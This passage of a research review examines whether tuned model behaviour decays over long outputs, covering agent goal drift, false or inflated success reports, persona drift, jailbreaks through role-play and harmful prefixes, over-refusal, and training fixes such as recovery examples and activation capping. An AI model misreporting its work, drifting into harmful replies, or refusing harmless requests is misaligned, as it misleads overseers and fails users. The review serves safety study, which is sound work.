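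In the goal-drift studies, agents' own accounts of their work often revealed such problems. When Arike and colleagues asked models at the end of a run which goal they were following, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named the wrong one, while GPT-4o mini, which had drifted furthest, usually did. Grok Code Fast 1 departed from its instructions by exporting personal records without anonymising them, but it told its user that it was doing so.

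Claims of success are harder to interpret. Chen and colleagues list declaring a half-finished job done among the typical failures of long tasks, but such a claim may be a mistake, a habit that rewards have encouraged, or a deliberate deception. After compaction, an agent may also report that it followed every instruction when it broke one that its summary had dropped. The report is false, but nothing in the agent's context contradicts it. To distinguish this from lying, an auditor would have to compare the report with both the full trace and the text in the model's context when it wrote the report. None of these experiments made that comparison, so they can't show whether false reports become more common late in a run.

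## Whether accuracy and honesty fall late in long answers

Long answers can contain false statements for the same mix of reasons as an agent's reports, and accuracy, faithfulness and honesty are easy to confuse when measuring them. A statement is accurate if it is true, and faithful if it matches a source in the prompt. A model is honest if it doesn't assert things it has reason to doubt. Suppose a source gives the wrong year for a bridge's opening. A summary that repeats the year is faithful but inaccurate. If the summary instead corrects the year without saying so, it is accurate but unfaithful. A model writing about the bridge from memory is dishonest, in this sense, if it states a year that it would reject when asked separately.

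### Summaries that stray from the source

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), a different group from the Yang and colleagues who measured the branching factor, tested how faithful summaries are to their sources in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*. Four tuned models summarised Wikipedia text of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, in either 100 to 200 words or about 30% of the source's length. One model split each sentence of a summary into single claims. Another scored how well each part of the source supported each claim, from 0 to 1, and kept the highest score.

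The group then cut each summary into five equal parts and measured how far the last part's average score fell below the average of the other four. These are the average drops over the eight source lengths, in hundredths of a point:

| Model | Short summaries | Long summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 9.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 6.6 | 8.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 4.8 | 0.7 |

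The averages use the paper's appendix figures because its main text labels GPT-4o mini's results for long summaries as Llama's. Llama's long summaries of scientific papers and government reports also got worse in their last fifth at every source length.

The researchers describe the problem as more severe in long summaries, but that is true of only two of the four models. In their data, the drop also seems to depend on how near the summary is to its end, rather than on how many tokens came before. With 7,000-token sources, Llama's short summaries averaged 279 words, and the last fifth, from about word 220, scored 0.70. In its long summaries, which averaged 834 words, the same word positions fall in the second fifth, which scored 0.79. The score dropped to 0.67 only in the last fifth, after about word 670. If the effect of training faded with token position, scores for both lengths should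 have dropped at about the same word.

The late drop in faithfulness doesn't seem to be due only to summaries putting the main points first and leaving minor, error-prone details for the end. When the group scored human-written summaries of news articles in the same way, their faithfulness dipped in the middle and then recovered, whereas Llama's fell below 0.6 at the end. The scoring may still exaggerate the drop, because a closing sentence that accurately combines ten passages may not match any one of them well, and models often end with such sentences.

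The group's other explanation is that a model attends more to its own text and less to the source as the summary grows. By their measure, attention was nearly four times as high for the last sentence of Llama's summaries as for the first or middle one, but about equal for all three in Mistral's. This is a correlation across two models, and the remedies they tried give a better test of it:

| Method, with 7,000-token sources | First four fifths | Last fifth |
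|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct alone | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Summarise chunks separately, then merge | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Sparse attention | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Llama tuned for long outputs | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Context-aware decoding | 0.80 | 0.64 |

Context-aware decoding favours words that the source makes more likely. It improved the rest of the summary but left the last fifth unchanged, though it should have helped most there if neglect of the source caused the late errors. Summarising in chunks nearly removed the drop, but this avoids the problem, because the model never has to summarise the whole source at once.

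The model tuned for long outputs had extra training on long examples, followed by DPO. The last fifth of its summaries improved even though they averaged 3,291 words, about four times as long as the original model's. But the fourth fifth scored only 0.63, which doesn't show up in the group's measure of late decline because the measure averages it with the three before. The improvement can't be attributed to preference tuning because the extra training changed both the examples and the preferences.

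### Accurate statements tend to come first

Most research on accuracy by position uses biographies, which are full of facts that can be checked. *FActScore* (2023) found that later facts were less accurate in every model it tested. It suggested two reasons: details such as nationality and profession come early and are common in training data, and early errors may cause later ones. *Investigating Factuality in Long-Form Text Generation* (Tu, Meng and colleagues, 2024) found the same general decline in stronger models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

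Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) made the best attempt to separate the causes, in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. When they asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the claims were correct at 100 words and 90.5% at 500.

One experiment tested whether the length of the preceding text affected accuracy. It asked for a 200-word section on a person's career after a section on their early life, and varied only the length of the first section. Accuracy in the career section barely changed, from 92.50% after about 100 words to 92.26% after about 400.

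The amount the model had to write about one subject did matter. When GPT-4o wrote biographies with 200 words on early life and 200 on career, they were 88.3% accurate, compared with 86.0% when it wrote 400 words on only one of these topics. The researchers conclude that the model uses up its most reliable facts and then turns to doubtful ones. In one example, when the requested length rose from 100 words to 200, the model added a wrong date for a judge's promotion. This is a form of padding, and better training against false statements might reduce it by teaching the model to stop, but it isn't evidence that existing training has lost its effect by word 400.

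These answers are short, and GPT-4o is an old model. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) tested eleven newer open models, all tuned, and checked their claims using Claude with web search. On open-ended factual questions, the share of unsupported claims rose from about 11% at the start of an answer to 28% at the end for Qwen3-32B, and from 63% to about 72% for Qwen3-0.6B.

Chakrabarti argues that larger models become unreliable faster, since the first of those rises is 153% of the starting rate and the second only 14%. But dividing by the starting rate makes a rise look smaller in models that start with a high rate. In percentage points, the 4B version had the largest rise among the Qwen3 models, at about 23, compared with 17 for the 32B version. The 32B model was also far more accurate at the end of its answers than the 0.6B model was at the beginning.

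### Whether one error leads to another

A model may also repeat or defend an earlier error because doing so is consistent with the text it has already written. In an example from *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), GPT-4 justified a wrong answer by naming 13 as a factor of 9677. When asked separately whether 13 is a factor, it correctly answered no.

Researchers have since disagreed about how much this matters over a long answer. Zhao's group made the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false, for instance by moving Harrison Ford's date of birth by a year and a day, and had the model continue. Accuracy in the next sentence fell only from 92.0% to 91.5%, and over the whole continuation it rose slightly. But few later facts about an actor depend on his exact birthday, so a false profession might have lowered accuracy more.

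Chakrabarti found a stronger link between neighbouring errors. In answers by Qwen3-8B that mixed supported and unsupported claims, 50% of the claims that followed an unsupported claim were also unsupported, compared with 29% of those that followed a supported one. The two studies' results are closer than they look, as both can be expressed as correlations. Zhao's group measured a correlation of about 0.1 between neighbouring errors in GPT-4o's biographies. For yes-or-no data like Chakrabarti's, the correlation is roughly the difference between the two rates, which is 0.21 for Qwen3-8B and 0.06 for Qwen3-0.6B.

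The effect of links this size levels off too quickly to explain a steady decline. When Qwen3-8B's two rates are applied repeatedly, starting from a supported claim, the chance of an unsupported claim is 29% one claim later, 35% two claims later and 36% three claims later, and it never passes 37%. Chakrabarti's error rates, however, keep rising through the whole answer. Something else must be contributing, unless the effects of an error last much longer than one claim.

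Errors may also cluster because a model knows less about some parts of a topic. Chakrabarti tried to show causation by adjusting the model's next-word probabilities at risky points, which cut unsupported claims in the rest of the answer by 35% to 74%. But the adjustment used a larger model's probabilities for each candidate word, so some of the benefit may have come from that model's knowledge.

In *HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026), newer models still made more errors in later turns of a conversation, except in coding, where they made fewer. The study used 950 opening questions on law, medicine, research and coding, and another model asked the follow-ups. Outside coding, models had to cite sources, and the researchers checked both that the cited work existed and that it supported the claim. This measure therefore combines accuracy with faithfulness to a source the model chose.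 Even Claude Opus 4.5 with web search got about 30% of claims wrong. The researchers attribute the rise in errors to early mistakes that carry forward, but follow-up questions may also call for more obscure details, much as a longer biography does.

### Claims that the model would reject

A model's accuracy can fall without any change in its honesty if it has no reason to doubt what it says. Tu's group came closest to testing whether honesty changes with position in an answer. They split models' answers into claims, turned each claim into a question with a proposed answer and the option "None of the above", and asked the same models each question separately.

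The models asserted some false claims that they rejected on a second look. But even the strongest models generally accepted only about half of their own true claims, so a rejection is weak evidence of real doubt. Adding the "None of the above" option led ChatGPT to reject more true claims from late in an answer than from early on, which suggests that its later statements were less secure.

The group also found that unsupported claims could become more common late in an answer without much change in how the model judged them. Suppose a model would reject 40% of its false claims, wherever they appear. If 10 of its first 100 claims are false and 30 of its last 100 are, it would reject 4 of the false claims in the first 100 and 12 in the last 100. The number of claims it makes but would reject triples, although the share of false claims it would reject stays the same.

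A writer can honestly include doubtful facts by saying that they are doubtful. *UNCLE* (2025) compared ten models and found that they expressed uncertainty less often in long answers than in short ones. It compared whole answers, so it doesn't show whether hedging is sparse from the start or fades as the answer goes on.

A model's internal signs of uncertainty seem to fade after an error. Chakrabarti measured uncertainty with semantic entropy, which is high when repeated samples from a model differ in meaning. For Qwen3-8B, it averaged 0.26 nats on the first claim in a run of unsupported claims and 0.17 nats on the claims directly after it. Because the model showed less uncertainty about the later claims, they are less dishonest by the definition used here, but they are also harder to catch with any method that relies on the model's own uncertainty.

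Whether a model corrects itself may depend more on its training than on how late the error comes. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often missed errors in their own output that they could correct when someone else presented them, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. Forcing the model to write "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%. The paper links the problem to training data with few examples of correction. Safety data has a similar shortage of late refusals. A lack of correction examples would affect early errors as well as late ones.

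### Whether base models decline too

Late errors are evidence that tuning loses its hold only if tuned models are more accurate than their base models and lose that advantage as the answer goes on. It isn't clear that they have this advantage. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that base training would produce false statements even if its data contained no errors, so base models can't be assumed to be accurate. But a base model can recall facts better than its tuned version. In a competition to list all the correct answers to factual queries, Khalil and Mourad (2026), in *The Instruction Tax on Factual Recall*, scored 0.68 with a base model and 0.57 with its tuned version. *ListQA* (2026) found the opposite on its own list questions, where tuning substantially improved all three models compared. Moving back towards the base model would probably mean fewer refusals, but it could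 make factual answers better or worse.

*Know When To Stop* (Spataru, Hambro and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to directly comparing base and chat models by position in the answer. Its drift score splits each generated biography at the point that best separates correct facts from incorrect ones, then averages the share of facts before that point that are correct and the share after it that are incorrect. A score of 1 means that every correct fact came before every incorrect one. Llama-2-70B averaged 0.78 and its chat version 0.77, so the base model showed the same pattern as the chat model.

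The score can be high even for answers with no real decline. For example, if ten facts alternate between right and wrong, starting with a right one, a split after the first fact gives 100% correct before the split and 56% incorrect after it, for a score of 0.78. The researchers allowed for chance by shuffling the facts, and still found significant drift in more than 40% of the base model's biographies. That is good evidence that base models decline too, but the near-equal averages don't show that the two models decline at the same rate.

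The two models also wrote separate sets of biographies from different prompts, and prompts can affect tuned and base models very differently. In *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026), asking for a set length and structure cut two tuned models' hallucination rates from 83.6% and 72.8% to 12.3% and 14.8%. The base model's rate fell only from 92.9% to 90.4%, because it didn't follow the instruction.

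A proper test would have the base model and the tuned model continue the same text. Researchers could take long answers written by each model, cut them after 100, 500 and 2,000 tokens, and have both models write the next few sentences. If tuning's effect on accuracy fades, the tuned model's lead should shrink as the cut moves later. If both models get worse by the same amount, the cause is more likely to be harder facts or the preceding text. Testing the SFT checkpoint as well would separate the effect of preference tuning from that of supervised fine-tuning.

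No study of text models appears to have done this. *CONCOR* (2026) uses half of the design on models that describe images, changing the method that generates the opening while keeping the method for the continuation fixed. Openings from four techniques meant to reduce hallucination raised the hallucination rate in the continuation from 21.3% to between 22.5% and 23.3%, so the source of the opening can affect the hallucination rate later in the answer even when the continuation method stays the same.

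To test honesty as well, researchers would need to ask each model in a fresh conversation about the claims in its continuation and count the false claims it rejects. They would also need to check whether the continuation had flagged those claims as uncertain, since a model that writes "possibly 1943" has not asserted the date.

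## Whether style and character hold over length

Character is in one way easier to study than accuracy, because a base model has no default character. If a text begins as a pirate's speech, the base model will continue it in the same voice. Tuning produces the polite, even-tempered assistant that normally answers, as well as the stylistic words that make up much of the early gap between tuned and base models. If tuning wore off in long conversations, that assistant should gradually disappear.

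Users can also request a different character or style, usually in the system prompt, for example by telling the model to answer as a vampire or always reply in French. Training stores the default assistant in the model's weights, whereas a requested persona exists only as text near the top of the context. The requested persona can fade while the default assistant returns, as when a model playing a vampire starts to write "As an AI" after fifty exchanges. Researchers call a shift away from either one "persona drift", so persona drift doesn't always mean that the effect of tuning has weakened.

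### Requested characters fade into the assistant

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven tuned models play eight fictional characters, including the vampire Lestat and the computer HAL 9000, in conversations of just over 100 rounds. Some conversations were interviews about the character's life. Others were series of ordinary requests from real users, such as a shortbread recipe or a plan for four days in Lyon. The longest conversation ran to 110,000 tokens, and all fitted within the models' context windows.

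A judge model scored every reply from 1 to 5 on knowledge (how well it fitted the character's background), style (how well it matched the character's personality) and consistency (whether it avoided references to being a language model). All three scores fell over the conversation, and fell further with ordinary requests than in interviews. That difference remained when the researchers compared conversations with similar numbers of tokens, so length can't be the only cause. A request for a recipe does little to prompt a model to sound like a vampire, and every plain reply adds to the text that later replies may imitate.

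To find out what replaced the characters, the group cut the conversations at ten points, asked the same test questions after each cut, and compared the answers with those of the same models without a persona. On personality questions, the characters' answers moved away from their known profiles and towards the plain assistant's. The group also searched for word patterns that distinguished the two sets of answers, such as "Gaston" with "fights" in the characters' answers and "As an AI" in the plain assistant's. They found 41% fewer such patterns after the full conversations than at the start.

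Refusals moved in the same direction. At first the characters complied with harmful requests more often than the plain assistant, but their refusal rate rose towards the assistant's over the conversation. Gemma 3 27B, playing Lestat, gave an in-character answer to a question about hurting someone at the start, but flatly refused it after 102 rounds. Over-refusal also rose in the interviews. The same model, playing a witch, eventually refused a harmless question about staging a massacre for a television show.

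A slide back towards their base versions would not explain why these models called themselves AIs and refused more. The researchers suggest that "strong pretrained priors" override the persona description, but the habits that return came from tuning. The habit of following instructions given much earlier does seem to weaken, as in Shen and colleagues' long conversations, and in these models the default character outlasted it.

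With ordinary requests, the assistant without a persona also gave worse answers to general instructions in later rounds. The size of that decline is uncertain because the judge model's ratings on this measure agreed with a human's only slightly more than chance. Larger models kept their personas better, though even Gemini 2.5 Flash lost some of its persona.

### Instruction drift and reminders

Concern about whether models keep up a requested behaviour in long conversations goes back to *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024). The researchers had two copies of a chatbot talk to each other, each with its own system prompt, such as an instruction to always reply in French. At each round, they replaced the latest user message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist, and a short program checked whether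 the answer was in French. In 200 conversations with Llama-2-70B-Chat, the model followed its system prompt significantly less within eight rounds. It also gradually adopted the other copy's instruction.

The researchers call this instruction drift, and they suspected attention was the cause. In one attention head of a smaller Llama-2 model, the share of attention on the system prompt dropped sharply between replies but stayed nearly flat within each one. If that holds in general, a model should follow its instructions better in a long uninterrupted answer than in a conversation of the same length. The evidence is thin, since it comes from 12 conversations within a 4,096-token context. Wu and colleagues later measured falling attention to the input within long reasoning chains, which suggests that attention doesn't stay flat as an answer gets longer.

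Li's group then tried to reverse the decay with a method called split-softmax, which raises the system prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, where k is between 0 and 1, and scales down everything else. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes 32%. For the same loss of accuracy on a general knowledge test, split-softmax matched or beat repeating the system prompt before user messages. It worked better in early rounds, while repetition worked better in later ones. These results don't prove that decaying attention caused the drift, because giving an instruction more weight could help even if the drift had another cause.

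Newer models still drift, and reminders still help only partly. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open models play a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day. They ran 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. After every four messages, four judge models rated the student's symptoms on a clinical scale from 0 to 54.

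In some conversations, the researchers added a two-sentence reminder or the full persona description, either on a fixed schedule or whenever the score had moved too far. In others, a monitor model wrote an instruction about the symptoms that had faded or become too strong. Each addition stayed in the student model's context only while it wrote its next message.

| Added text | First rating | Last rating | Reduction in the later rate of decline |
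|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | – |
| Short reminder, fixed schedule | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Short reminder, after drift | 26.6 | 10.6 | 27% |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| Full persona, after drift | 26.2 | 12.9 | 38% |
| Specific instruction, after drift | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

The 87% covers only the decline after the second rating. Over the whole conversation, specific instructions cut the average loss by 61%, from 19.9 points to 7.7. The monitor also worked from the same 18 symptoms that the judges scored, which comes close to optimizing for the evaluation itself. Some of the decline may not be drift, since a student who has already described losing their homework doesn't need to show that symptom in every later message.

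The models could still stay in character late in a conversation when the persona description had been repeated recently. When the full description was repeated on a fixed schedule, the score rose by an average of 0.8 points across intervals with a reminder and fell by an average of 5.2 across the others, though the 5.2 includes the steep early drop. The fall after each reminder suggests that one reply in character isn't enough to keep the next ones in character.

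### A direction for the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the default character in the hidden states of Gemma 2 27B, Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They found it in four steps:

1. Have the model play each of 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, while answering the same 240 questions.
2. For each role, average the hidden states over the answers that a judge model considers in character.
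3. Average the hidden states in the same way when the model answers as itself.
4. Subtract the mean of the fully in-character role averages from the model's own average.

The result is a direction in the space of hidden states, called the Assistant Axis. Projecting a reply's hidden states onto it gives a single number for how close the reply is to the default assistant. Roles such as reviewer and consultant are close to the assistant, while bard and ghost are far from it. When the researchers pushed Qwen away from the assistant end of the axis and told it to act as an economist, it described being born in São Paulo.

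They also applied the axis to the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B. Pushing these models towards the assistant end made them more likely to complete "My job is to" with supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. Tuning therefore seems to have built the assistant largely from characters that the base model could already write.

The group next simulated conversations of up to 15 turns. Each pairing of a tested model and a simulated user had 100 conversations on each of four subjects. All three models stayed near the assistant end when helping with coding and writing, but they drifted well away from it in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All four subjects had the same limit on turns, so the number of turns explains the difference poorly.

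The wording of the user's latest message predicted the position of the next reply fairly well, with an R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 would be perfect. It hardly predicted the change from the previous reply, with an R² of 0.10. Lu's group concludes that the model's position depends mainly on the latest message rather than on its previous position. But a message from the middle of a therapy conversation also contains clues about what came earlier, so this analysis can't fully separate the effect of the latest message from the effect of the history.

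One of their case studies gives clearer evidence against length as the main cause. When Qwen was prompted to play a broker of inside information, its replies moved far from the assistant end. They moved back toward it when the user later asked ordinary questions about researching investments, even though the conversation had grown longer. In half of the samples, Qwen then refused a request about obtaining a fake passport, though it had consistently given unethical information earlier.

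### Drift, harmful replies and activation capping

To test whether drift was linked to harm, the researchers asked for one reply in a role and then asked a harmful question. The further the first reply was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.52. Harmful answers were very rare when the first reply was close to the assistant end. Distance wasn't the only factor, since demons gave harmful answers more often than angels, though both were about equally far from that end.

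This test lasts only two turns, but harmful drift also appeared in longer simulated conversations where nobody tried to trick the model. Qwen encouraged a user who believed they had awakened it, even after the user said their family was worried. Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind. These are the best examples here of the trained character weakening during a conversation, and in both cases the subject matter caused the change.

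Lu's group countered the drift with activation capping, which stops the hidden state from moving too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v × min(h·v − τ, 0)

Here h is the hidden state at one layer, v is the axis scaled to length 1, h·v is the projection of h onto that axis, and τ is the lowest projection allowed. If τ is 5 and the projection is 3, the formula adds 2v to h, which raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum is zero and h stays the same.

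Capping 8 of Qwen's 64 layers, or 16 of Llama's 80, cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60%. Overall scores on instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence did not fall. When the researchers replayed the troubling conversations with capping, the models hedged more and suggested that distressed users turn to other people.

Capping probably does more harm than those scores imply. The researchers tried many settings and chose the best using the same kinds of test they report, so new tests may show a worse trade-off. They set τ near the average for ordinary assistant replies, so capping also alters many replies that had nothing wrong with them. None of the four benchmarks measures fiction or role-play, where a pull towards the assistant character seems most likely to do damage. The method also needs access to a model's hidden states, and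 the researchers did not test it on a frontier model or with reasoning switched on.

### Content and length in real coding sessions

To separate the effects of content and length, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ContextEcho*, used 57 real coding-agent sessions of up to 2,484 user messages. They copied each session at several points, told the model in each copy to set the task aside, and asked it questions such as which programming language was its favourite. They also asked the same questions after meaningless text with the same length and turn structure. A judge model scored from 0 to 3 how well each answer kept to the usual assistant manner.

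In tests of 23 models on one long session, 17 scored at least 0.30 points lower after the real history than after filler. One model said after the filler that it had no preferences, but chose Python after the real session.

Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had similar effects, while meaningless text did not. The shift was already present a tenth of the way through the sessions and then shrank slightly. A gradual loss of tuning with length would produce neither pattern. Compaction hardly changed the shift, with an average difference of 0.03 points over 169 summaries. Adding a short exchange restored the usual manner in nearly all models. However, the exchange included a statement that the models had no aesthetic preferences, so their later denials of having any are weak evidence that the original character had returned.

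The size of the effect is uncertain. When Claude Sonnet 5 was tested, the gap averaged only 0.165 points over all 57 sessions, and five judge models disagreed about whether it was above zero. Differences between models were more consistent. In a September 2026 extension, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20 points and GPT-6 had almost none.

Naming a favourite language is also a mild change compared with what Lu's group saw. Their models stayed close to the assistant character during coding, which would be consistent with Ding's questions detecting a more casual manner rather than a new character. In the corpus-wide tests, explicit questions about identity produced almost no shift. The change in manner did some practical harm, as a real history made four Claude models more likely to break an instruction to output only one command. Newer models often passed such strict format tests.

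### Long pieces that stop early or repeat

The conversations so far gave the models a new message to answer in every round. In a single long piece of writing, the model has to keep going without one, and it often stops far too soon. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On Stable Long-Form Generation*, asked models for texts of 5 to 500 sections and repeated each request five times. These are the results for 100 sections, or about 20,000 words:

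| Model | Average words | Standard deviation | Average sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 176 | 3 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 445 | 76 | 10 |
| GPT-4o mini | 959 | 326 | 7 |
| Falcon Mamba 7B | 1,291 | 716 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 1,854 | 41 | 21 |
| LongWriter-8B | 6,320 | 2,866 | 45 |

All the models failed when the request exceeded 50 sections. Some stopped early, some jumped from an early section to the last, and others fell into loops. Several of the models date from 2024, so the word counts are a poor guide to what current models can write.

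An early stop sometimes came with a sign-off such as "I hope these sections are helpful." He's group attributes this to the prompt dropping out of an overfull context, after which the model returns to its assistant persona. The return to the persona is plausible, but the lost prompt isn't, because a thousand words comes nowhere near filling these models' contexts. Sign-offs are also a habit from tuning. Earlier work that He's group cites blames early stopping on the shortage of long examples in SFT data, which would teach a model that answers end after a page or two.

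Their remedy supports this. As Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote, software blocked the end-of-text token and common sign-offs until the final section, and raised the probability of the next section's title when it was due. The average length rose to 15,651 words. A judge model scored the quality at 86.7%, the same as for Qwen's much shorter unaided texts, and generation was about 11% slower. Qwen could evidently write more than it did unaided, although the software did some of the planning by keeping track of the sections.

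Small rules can also make a tuned model write shorter answers. In *One Token Away from Collapse* (2026), answers from Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B were only about half their usual length under rules such as avoiding commas. When the models wrote freely first and then rewrote the text to fit the rule, they kept 91% to 96% of the length. *LARFT* (2026) attributes missed length targets to a poor sense of length, and training that sense raised scores by 20.6 points on average. Both results suggest that the problem is often in how the model plans its answer, rather than in the effects of training fading as the text grows.

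Preference tuning can't be the whole explanation for early stopping. He et al. note that older translation systems also stopped too soon on long sentences, and that some gave their highest score to an empty translation. They also found that attention to the instructions collapsed or became erratic before some failures. But Falcon Mamba, which has no attention mechanism, failed too, and its output length varied more, relative to its average, than that of any other model in the table.

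Training a model to write long texts can keep it from stopping too early but make it repeat itself. LongWriter-Zero-32B learned to write long texts through reinforcement learning. *POLARIS* (2026) reports that in a typical story from this model, 58% of the non-empty lines exactly repeated earlier lines, and that repetition increased with length. The model wrote a median of about 11,000 words whether the prompt asked for 2,000 to 3,000 or 8,000 to 12,000.

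*Instruction Capacity* (2026) found a more general limit in a task where models had to replace some of the words in a text. The risk of losing the text altogether grew with its length and with the share of words to replace, but not with the number of instructions. The risk at each new line also rose, though the experiment can't separate the effect of how far the model had got in its answer from the effect of the text's total size. Heavier demands on the model explain this result at least as well as fading instructions do.

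None of these studies compares a tuned model with its own base version on the same long text, so they can't show how much of the repetition comes from tuning. Researchers could easily test whether tuning causes early stopping by giving a base model, its SFT checkpoint and the final model the same unfinished novel and recording the probability each assigns to the end-of-text token after every chapter. If the SFT and final models assign that token a much higher probability after chapter two than the base model does, tuning is making them stop early.

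## Training fixes and what they cost

Training on longer examples might fix a model that ends a novel after two chapters, and training on longer conversations might help one that drops an assigned character. Researchers have worked much more on a different weakness, which is models' tendency to continue a harmful answer once it has begun. Most of their fixes work well over the first hundred tokens or so. However, the fixes can make models refuse harmless requests and lose some ability, and a little further training can remove the protection.

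### Examples that turn back

The simplest fix supplies the late refusals that ordinary training data lacks. Qi and colleagues collected 256 sets of three texts: a harmful request x, a harmful answer h and a refusal r. They cut the harmful answer off after k tokens and trained the model to write the refusal from there, while ordinary requests held the rest of its behaviour in place. The training minimises

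0.2 × average of −ln P(r | x, first k tokens of h) + 0.8 × average of −ln P(y′ | x′),

where x′ is a harmless instruction and y′ is the answer the model gave before this training. Half the time k is zero, which gives an ordinary refusal example. Otherwise it is a random number from 1 to 100.

The model is given the harmful opening as context but is not trained to write it, because the loss is computed only on the refusal's tokens. One example breaks off during its first numbered step and goes straight to "I cannot fulfill your request."

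Qi's group gave Llama-2-7B-Chat this extra training. These are the shares of harmful answers after harmful openings of different lengths:

| Length of opening | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 5 tokens | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| 10 tokens | 51.5% | 2.9% |
| 20 tokens | 56.1% | 3.4% |
| 40 tokens | 57.0% | 4.5% |

The training also helped when nobody supplied an opening. Trying many sampling settings produced harmful answers to 54.9% of requests before the training and 11.3% after it. The model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of instruction following, fell from 51.8% to 49.5%. Its scores on five tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code changed by at most 1.3 points.

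All the openings in that table are shorter than the longest ones in training. Zhang and colleagues, who ran the Any-Depth Alignment tests, tried much longer ones on a recovery-trained Gemma-2-9B. After 100 harmful tokens, the model refused about 90% of requests. After 500, it refused between 47% and 61% across four sets of requests, while the untreated model refused between 0% and 1.3%. If the recovery training stopped at 100 tokens, as Qi's did, its effect partly carries over to openings five times as long.

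*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* shows the same fading over shorter distances. When trained on openings of exactly 50 tokens, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers after 3.8% of 25-token openings, 9.0% of 50-token openings and 20.9% of 100-token openings. When trained on ordinary refusal examples instead, it gave harmful answers between 75% and 84% of the time at every length.

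A little harmless fine-tuning can also erase the recovery behavior. When Zhang's group fine-tuned the recovery-trained Gemma for just 50 steps on Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions, its refusal rate at 100 tokens dropped from 90% to 10%. Qi's group, by contrast, had found that recovery training made a model slightly more durable under harmless fine-tuning. Both results could be right if the older tendency to refuse at the first token survives fine-tuning better than the newer tendency to turn back later.

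Recovery training did little to protect Gemma from manipulated prompts. AutoDAN, which automatically rewrites requests to get past refusals, succeeded 94% of the time against the recovery-trained model and 92% against the model without that training. In this test, the model writes the harmful opening itself and the rewritten request stays in the context, which may make the answer harder to abandon than after a plain request.

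Recovery training's effect on over-refusal depended on the model. On XSTest, a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, Gemma's refusal rate fell from 14.0% to 12.8%. Llama-2 became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

### Training on the worst position

Recovery examples teach a model to abandon a harmful answer that began at the first token, but they help less when harmful text appears partway through a refusal. In that case, the Llama-2 model trained on 50-token openings still gave harmful answers 18% to 34% of the time.

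*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* tries a form of adversarial training. For each refusal, the method scores 32 positions by how strongly the current model would favour continuing harmful text there over restarting the refusal. It then trains the model to recover at the position with the worst score. That position can change as the model improves, so the training keeps targeting whichever position the model currently handles worst.

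This cut the failure rate for harmful text inside a refusal to between 2.7% and 5.9%. For harmful openings at the start of an answer, the method had no consistent advantage over recovery examples. These are the shares of harmful answers after 100-token openings:

| Model | Recovery examples | Worst position |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 20.9% | 21.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 29.0% | 23.1% |
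| Gemma-2-9B | 22.6% | 29.2% |

Gemma did worse with the new method at every length tested. Each method helps most in the situation it trains for. The researchers present their method as a first attempt at a defence. Their main results cover only attacks, not ability or over-refusal.

### A penalty for failing to recover

Young proposes putting recovery into the training objective itself. The trainer chooses a set R of recovery tokens, such as "Sorry", and a collection of harmful openings. To the usual terms for expected harm and KL divergence, Young adds

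μ × average over harmful openings of the sum over t of γ^(t−1) × (1 − P(next token is in R)).

μ sets the strength of the penalty, and γ, which is at most 1, reduces it at later positions. The trainer supplies the harmful openings, so the model can learn to recover from them even if it almost never begins a harmful answer itself.

Past the harm horizon, the best model under this objective has a simple form. If the base model gives the recovery tokens a combined probability of p₀, the new probability p satisfies

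ln( p / (1 − p) ) = ln( p₀ / (1 − p₀) ) + μγ^(t−1).

The penalty therefore adds a fixed amount to the log-odds of recovery. With μ = 5, γ = 1 and p₀ = 0.02, the odds rise from 0.0204 to 3.03, which makes the probability of recovery 0.75. A full reward for a late refusal would have the same effect if the KL coefficient were 0.2, so the penalty in effect restores a reward that the harm score no longer provides.

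Recovery is much harder to produce when the base model rarely recovers. At p₀ = 0.0001, the same penalty raises the probability of recovery only to 1.5%. An even chance would need μ = 9.2 and a divergence of 3.9 nats at that position. Discounting also greatly weakens the penalty at later positions. With γ = 0.99 and p₀ back at 0.02, the probability of recovery is 75% at the first position, 11% at position 101 and 2.1% at position 501, so the discounted penalty would be another shallow fix.

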